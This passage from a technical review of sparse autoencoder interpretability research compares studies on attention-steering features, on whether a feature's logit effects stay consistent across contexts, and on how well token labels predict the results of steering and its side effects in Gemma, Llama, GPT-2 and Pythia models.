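where d_head is the number of dimensions in the head's queries and keys. Applying softmax across all features j then gives a simulated share of attention from i to each j.

Liu and Deng define two kinds of attention feature. A query specialist gives more than 95% of its simulated attention to ten features in at least one head. A key hub receives an average of more than 25% from the ten features that attend to it most in at least one head.

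| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

These shares also depend on the cutoffs, and they come from an artificial setup in which every feature in the dictionary competes as a key. In a real text, only a few hundred features may be active at a time, and attention also depends on the distance between positions, which the formula leaves out. Liu and Deng suggest that Llama's low figures partly reflect its larger dictionary, in which each feature competes with twice as many others as in Gemma-2-9B.

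The ablation test is therefore more important than the shares. For query specialists, Liu and Deng removed the feature where it was most active and measured how much the predicted head's attention pattern changed. Depending on the layer, the median change was 43 to 2,161 times the change from removing a baseline feature with a similar decoder length, and the specialist had the larger effect in 93% to 100% of pairs. For key hubs, they measured the change in attention from later positions in the text. The median ratio was 9 to 37, and the hub had the larger effect in 88% to 98% of pairs.

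The results support the claim that one can identify from the weights which features steer attention, and even which head they affect. But as in the earlier ablation, the baselines matched the length of the decoder vector and not the activation, which weakens the comparison. Key hubs also had small effects in absolute terms. Removing one typically changed the average attention to its position by about 0.1 percentage points, though this average includes many later positions that may have no reason to attend there.

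Liu and Deng's account of how attention steering varies with depth is less convincing. They average each feature's scores over all keys and find that the totals in Gemma are highest in the middle layers. In Llama the averages are almost all negative, but their magnitude also peaks in the middle layers. Adding a constant to all the scores for one query doesn't change attention, just as adding a constant to all logits doesn't change probabilities. The average over all keys is such a constant, so its size doesn't show how strongly a feature steers attention.

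The number of specialists in the Gemma models rises and falls every two layers, which matches Gemma-2's alternation between layers that attend only to nearby text and layers that attend to all of it. The pattern is absent in Llama, which doesn't alternate its layers this way.

Liu and Deng describe features with coherent token lists and features that steer attention as two populations, but the definitions allow a feature to belong to both. In the Gemma models and the later layers of Llama, features with coherent output tokens tended to have lower attention scores than the rest, though the scores of the two groups overlapped considerably. In some early layers of Llama, features that recognise input tokens had higher attention scores than others, which makes sense if later positions need to find those tokens.

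An unreadable token list is therefore not evidence that a feature does nothing. Clustering by output tokens would scatter features that steer attention across groups based on weak and possibly accidental token effects. It would be better to group these features separately by their query and key contributions. Some features would still be unexplained, because these projections cover only the logits and the next layer's attention scores, and a feature may instead affect an MLP or a head several layers later.

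## Whether a feature's token effects stay the same across contexts

An SAE feature always writes in the same direction, so its static token list never changes. But most features sit well before the end of the model, and later layers process what a feature adds together with everything else in the residual stream, so the same addition can change the logits differently on different prompts. To measure how much these changes differ, Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in as many as 64 contexts and compared the results.

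### Removing one feature in many contexts

An SAE approximates the model's activation vector x as

x̄ = b + Σ_i f_i · d_i

with activations f_i, decoder vectors d_i and a constant b. For each context in which feature j is active, Hoang and colleagues run the later layers twice. The first run uses x̄ in place of x at the position where the model predicts the answer. The second uses x̄ − f_j · d_j, the same approximation without the feature. The effect of the removal is the difference in logits:

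Δ = logits(x̄ − f_j · d_j) − logits(x̄)

A negative entry in Δ means the feature was raising that token's logit. The later layers respond normally in both runs, so Δ measures the feature's total effect.

The first run, which uses the SAE's full approximation, is the baseline because the approximation has its own error. Suppose a token's logit is 8.0 in the unmodified model, 7.2 with the full approximation and 6.9 without the feature. Comparing the last figure with the unmodified model would give an effect of −1.1, but the feature accounts for only −0.3, and the rest is approximation error. However, both runs use approximate activations, and later layers may respond to these differently than to the original activations.

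The result is one vector Δ per context, with an entry for each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma-2's vocabulary. To test whether these vectors share a direction, Hoang and colleagues average the cosine over all pairs of contexts:

C = average of cos(Δ_a, Δ_b) over all pairs a ≠ b

C is 1 if the removal always changes the logits in the same proportions, and close to 0 if the changes are unrelated. C doesn't depend on the size of each change. The Gram-matrix shortcut gives the same cosines from much shorter vectors.

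A feature counts as having one shared direction if C is at least 0.80. If each Δ is the sum of a part of length s that is the same in every context and a perpendicular part of length r that is unrelated between contexts, the cosine between any two effects is s²/(s² + r²). This reaches 0.80 only if the shared part is at least twice as long as the varying part.

### A feature that helps the model copy a word

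Take a feature that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. One prompt calls for "apple" and another for "car".

| Prompt | Change in "apple" | Change in "car" |
|---|---|---|
| The word to copy is "apple" | −1 | 0 |
| The word to copy is "car" | 0 | −1 |
| Average | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The two effects are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. The feature never supports "apple" and "car" at once, although the average makes it look as if it does. With 40 prompts and 40 different words, the average would be −0.025 for each word, and the token list would look like noise.

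The feature nonetheless supports whichever word the model should copy every time. A fixed token list can't express this, for the same reason it can't describe a successor head. But the pattern is easy to find by recording the change in the logit of each prompt's correct answer, which is −1 in both rows.

Hoang and colleagues call such features pointer-like, after the pointers in computer programs, which hold the location of a value instead of the value. A value-like feature carries fixed information, such as a fact about Paris, so one might expect it to have similar effects wherever it is active.

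### Five tasks and three types of SAE

To find features of both kinds, Hoang and colleagues used five tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Kind of feature expected |
|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | Find an earlier occurrence of a sequence of random words and repeat the word that followed it | Pointer-like |
| Word Content | Give the label that the prompt has assigned to certain trigger words | Pointer-like |
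| PrOntoQA | Apply a rule about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin" | Pointer-like |
| Token Translation | Translate a word into the language shown in the prompt's examples | Mixed |
| RAVEL | Name the country in which a city lies | Value-like |

All the experiments used the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The three types of SAE each had about 65,000 features and differed in how they kept most activations at zero. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero, and a TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest values. A Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE applies a similar limit across a batch of inputs and learns several nested dictionaries of increasing size.

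For each of the first four tasks, the researchers built 50,000 prompts that the model answered correctly, divided into 1,000 families whose prompts shared a template or set of examples. They selected features that were active at the final position in at least 90% of all prompts, and in at least 90% of the prompts within at least 90% of the families. This yielded between 4 and 78 features for each combination of task and SAE. They chose this rule to exclude features that respond only to particular words, which makes the selected features less likely to have a fixed token effect.

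For RAVEL, they trained a mask to find a small set of features that encode a city's country. Copying these features from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should change the model's answer from France to Japan without changing its answers about the city's language or continent. The masks selected 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE, 2,828 in the TopK SAE and 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE. The ReLU set is about a fifth of the dictionary, so many of its features probably have little to do with countries.

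The model's accuracy depends on the pointer-like features. Removing the nine TopK features selected for Word Content lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing such controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though the gap was small for copying with the ReLU SAE (95.7% against 98.3%).

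### How often the effects share a direction

When a feature's effects don't share one direction, Hoang and colleagues check for looser patterns in a fixed order:

1. The effects lie along one line but point both ways.
2. They fall into a few separate directions.
3. They lie in a space of at most eight dimensions.
4. They vary around an average direction in at most four dimensions.

A feature that fits none of these well can still get a label based on weaker evidence, such as "diffuse" for effects that spread over many dimensions. Features that fit no description have "undefined" geometry.

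The four prompt-dependent tasks produced 239 feature selections across the three SAEs, counting a feature once for each task it was selected for. Of these, 159 had undefined geometry, 74 were diffuse, three showed one shared direction, and three had some other low-dimensional pattern.

The 74 diffuse cases fit the copying example well, but whether a feature counts as diffuse depends partly on how many different answers the prompts require. The effects of a feature that copies three words need three dimensions, while copying 40 words takes about 40, well above the limit of eight. The 159 undefined cases are even less informative, because they could include a feature with an average cosine of 0.6, whose effects would be fairly consistent.

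For the factual features, Hoang and colleagues required at least eight contexts with a measurable effect and excluded features with too many near-zero effects.

| Outcome | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka Batch TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with enough evidence | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| One shared direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Some low-dimensional structure | 1,078 (14.0%) | 424 (36.3%) | 530 (30.3%) |
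| One line in both directions, or a few separate directions | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Diffuse | 1,860 (24.1%) | 277 (23.7%) | 452 (25.8%) |
| Undefined | 4,760 (61.7%) | 441 (37.8%) | 759 (43.4%) |

Factual features are clearly more structured than pointer-like ones, but at most 1.2% of them have one shared direction. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France might raise "Japan" in one prompt and the name of a language in another, depending on the phrasing. They do not trace individual features to confirm this.

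### Limits of the measurements

These results come from one layer of one model, and 13 more layers follow it. Features nearer the output have fewer layers in which their effects can diverge. The researchers chose the features through specific tasks and used at most 64 contexts for each, all from structured prompts. The thresholds are strict, and the researchers did not test whether the features are at least more consistent than random directions.

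Two details of the calculation could also affect the cosines. The formulas don't centre the logit changes, so a constant shift of all logits could raise or lower C, depending on whether the shift has the same sign in every context. Removing a feature also changes the final normalisation scale, which shifts each logit by an amount that depends on the model's logits. Because these differ between prompts, the feature's effects would vary somewhat even if later layers responded identically.

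### Why single-prompt ablations still support token labels

Differences in method may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the ablations in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, which supported token labels. Liu and Deng chose features based on their token lists, removed each one in a single text, and looked mainly at the logit of its top token. Hoang and colleagues chose features based on their role in a task, removed each one in many contexts, and compared changes across the whole vocabulary.

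Both results could hold for the same feature. Suppose removing a feature lowers the logit of "cold" by 1 in every context and moves each of the other 256,000 logits by 0.01, up or down at random in each context. These small changes have a combined length of 0.01 × √256,000, or about 5.1, so the cosine between the feature's effects in two contexts is 1/(1 + 5.1²), or about 0.04. The label "promotes cold" would be right in every context, even though the feature's overall effects would point in nearly unrelated directions.

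*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) provides more evidence for token labels. It tests whether ablating features whose decoder vectors align with one token lowers that token's logit more than ablating matched controls does. Unlike Liu and Deng's measure, this one accounts for the direction of the change. The drop was significant in 50 of 51 layer tests on Gemma-2-2B, but in only 27 of 51 on the newer Gemma-3-1B, mostly in later layers. So even for features with the simplest label, a single token, the effect of ablation depends on the model and the layer.

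Neither kind of study measures how reliably a labelled token responds across ordinary texts. To measure this, one would take a feature with a coherent token list, remove it in many contexts, and record the change in its top tokens each time, along with the average cosine. The feature could keep its token label if those tokens respond consistently, even if the effects on the rest of the vocabulary vary.

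### Input and output features in steering

Token labels are useful for steering, where a researcher strengthens a feature to push the model's text towards a concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) show in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that a feature with a clear token list can still be useless for steering. They distinguish input features, whose token lists match the tokens that activate them, from output features, which make the model produce the tokens on their lists.

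Both scores start from the 20 tokens at the top of a feature's static output list. To get the input score, Arad and colleagues take up to 100 sentences that activate the feature, note the token with the highest activation in each, and calculate what share of these tokens is on the list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strengthen the feature by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then take the listed token that ranks highest in the new prediction and calculate

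P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) · probability

The output score is P with the intervention minus P without it. For a token near the top of the ranking, the first factor in P is almost 1, so the score is close to the increase in the token's probability.

Among 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, input scores tended to be high in the first half of each model and output scores in the last third. Features in between usually scored low on both, and few features anywhere scored high on both.

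Two features of Gemma-2 illustrate the difference. One, in layer 8, has a token list made up of spellings of "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of about 0.000005. At high steering strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature does change the output, but later layers turn "primary" into a prediction of what usually follows it. The other feature, in layer 22, has a list made up of forms of "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair, and at a higher strength it only repeated "hair".

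To test whether the output score helps choose features, Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 prompts and counted how many listed tokens appeared in the generated text. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score above 0.9. Selecting random subsets of the same size did not change the average. Among later-layer features alone, selecting by output score raised the average from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4, so the score adds information beyond the feature's layer.

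The output score comes from a small steering experiment that counts the same tokens as the final test, so this result is less surprising than it looks. It shows that an effect on one neutral prompt carries over to other prompts, but it doesn't show that steering can be predicted from the token list alone.

A more independent test used AxBench, a benchmark on which SAE features had performed poorly. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, features with an output score of at least 0.1 scored 0.546 in layer 20 and 0.470 in layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's published SAE results of 0.191 and 0.140. But their own unfiltered runs scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter improved the scores by factors of only about 1.9 and 1.2. Prompting the model for the concept scored above 1.07 in both cases.

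### Predicting side effects before steering

The output score requires running the model with the feature strengthened. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict, without intervening on the model, how a feature will behave. For 300 features in each of four models, the study measures the effect of adding the feature's decoder vector, multiplied by 1.0, at the last position of a text. The texts include some that activate the feature strongly, some that barely activate it and some chosen at random.

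Duan measures stability as the average cosine between the logit change in each text and the mean change over all texts. Duan also measures collateral spread, which is the number of features in a later layer's SAE whose activations change by more than 0.05. A clean intervention should disturb few of these features.

The predictors include direct-logit statistics, which are the length of W_U d (the vector of the feature's static token effects), its largest entry, and how concentrated it is on a few tokens. These statistics don't include which tokens are affected, so a label such as "hair" isn't used in the prediction. Geometric predictors include the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors and "crowding", or how close the decoder vector is to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Other predictors describe how often the feature is active and which features are active alongside it.

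For each set of predictors, Duan trained a linear regression on four fifths of the features and tested it on the rest. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured values. The last column is for the regression that uses all predictors except activation strength.

| Model | Predicted quantity | Direct-logit statistics only | Geometry only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Stability | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
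| GPT-2 small | Collateral spread | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | Stability | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-70M | Collateral spread | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Stability | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Collateral spread | −0.04 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stability | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Collateral spread | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Direct-logit statistics predict stability moderately well in all four models, but how well they predict collateral spread varies by model, from not at all to substantially. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, co-activation statistics alone predicted stability less well than direct-logit statistics did. Co-activation statistics alone predicted collateral spread better than direct-logit statistics did in GPT-2 small (0.20) and Gemma (0.11), but much worse in Pythia (0.19).

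Some of this success may come from predicting the size of the effect. Decoder vectors in the Llama SAE differ in length, and adding a longer vector disturbs more features. After Duan adjusted the stability scores for effect size and activation strength, the correlation for direct-logit statistics in Llama fell from 0.33 to 0.07, while the combined predictors still had a correlation of 0.37. In Llama, then, direct-logit statistics alone predict little about stability beyond the size of the effect.

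Duan also used the predictions to choose features and tested those features on new texts. This table shows the stability of the features predicted to be cleanest and messiest, using each model's main set of predictors. Stability here ignores the sign of each cosine. The second column gives the number of layers after the intervention layer.

| Model | Layers remaining | Predicted clean | Predicted messy |
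|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The features predicted to be clean were more stable in Pythia and GPT-2. In Gemma and Llama the differences in stability were not significant, but the features predicted to be clean caused less collateral spread relative to the size of their effect, by about a quarter in Llama and 4% in Gemma.

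Stability differs much more between models than between the clean and messy groups, and it is far lower where many layers remain after the feature. Duan doesn't compare the models this way, and they also differ in size, training and type of SAE. But one would expect this pattern if later layers turn a fixed direction into different logit changes on different prompts.

The Gemma figures also bear on Hoang and colleagues' findings, because both studies intervene after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. With many contexts, an average pairwise cosine of 0.80 corresponds to a stability of roughly √0.80, or 0.89. The clean features in Pythia almost reach this level, while those in Gemma are far below it, even though Duan used a different SAE, ordinary Wikipedia text and features that no task had selected. Inconsistent effects at this layer are therefore unlikely to come only from the copying and country tasks.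 Repeating either measurement at several depths of one model would show whether the number of remaining layers is the cause.
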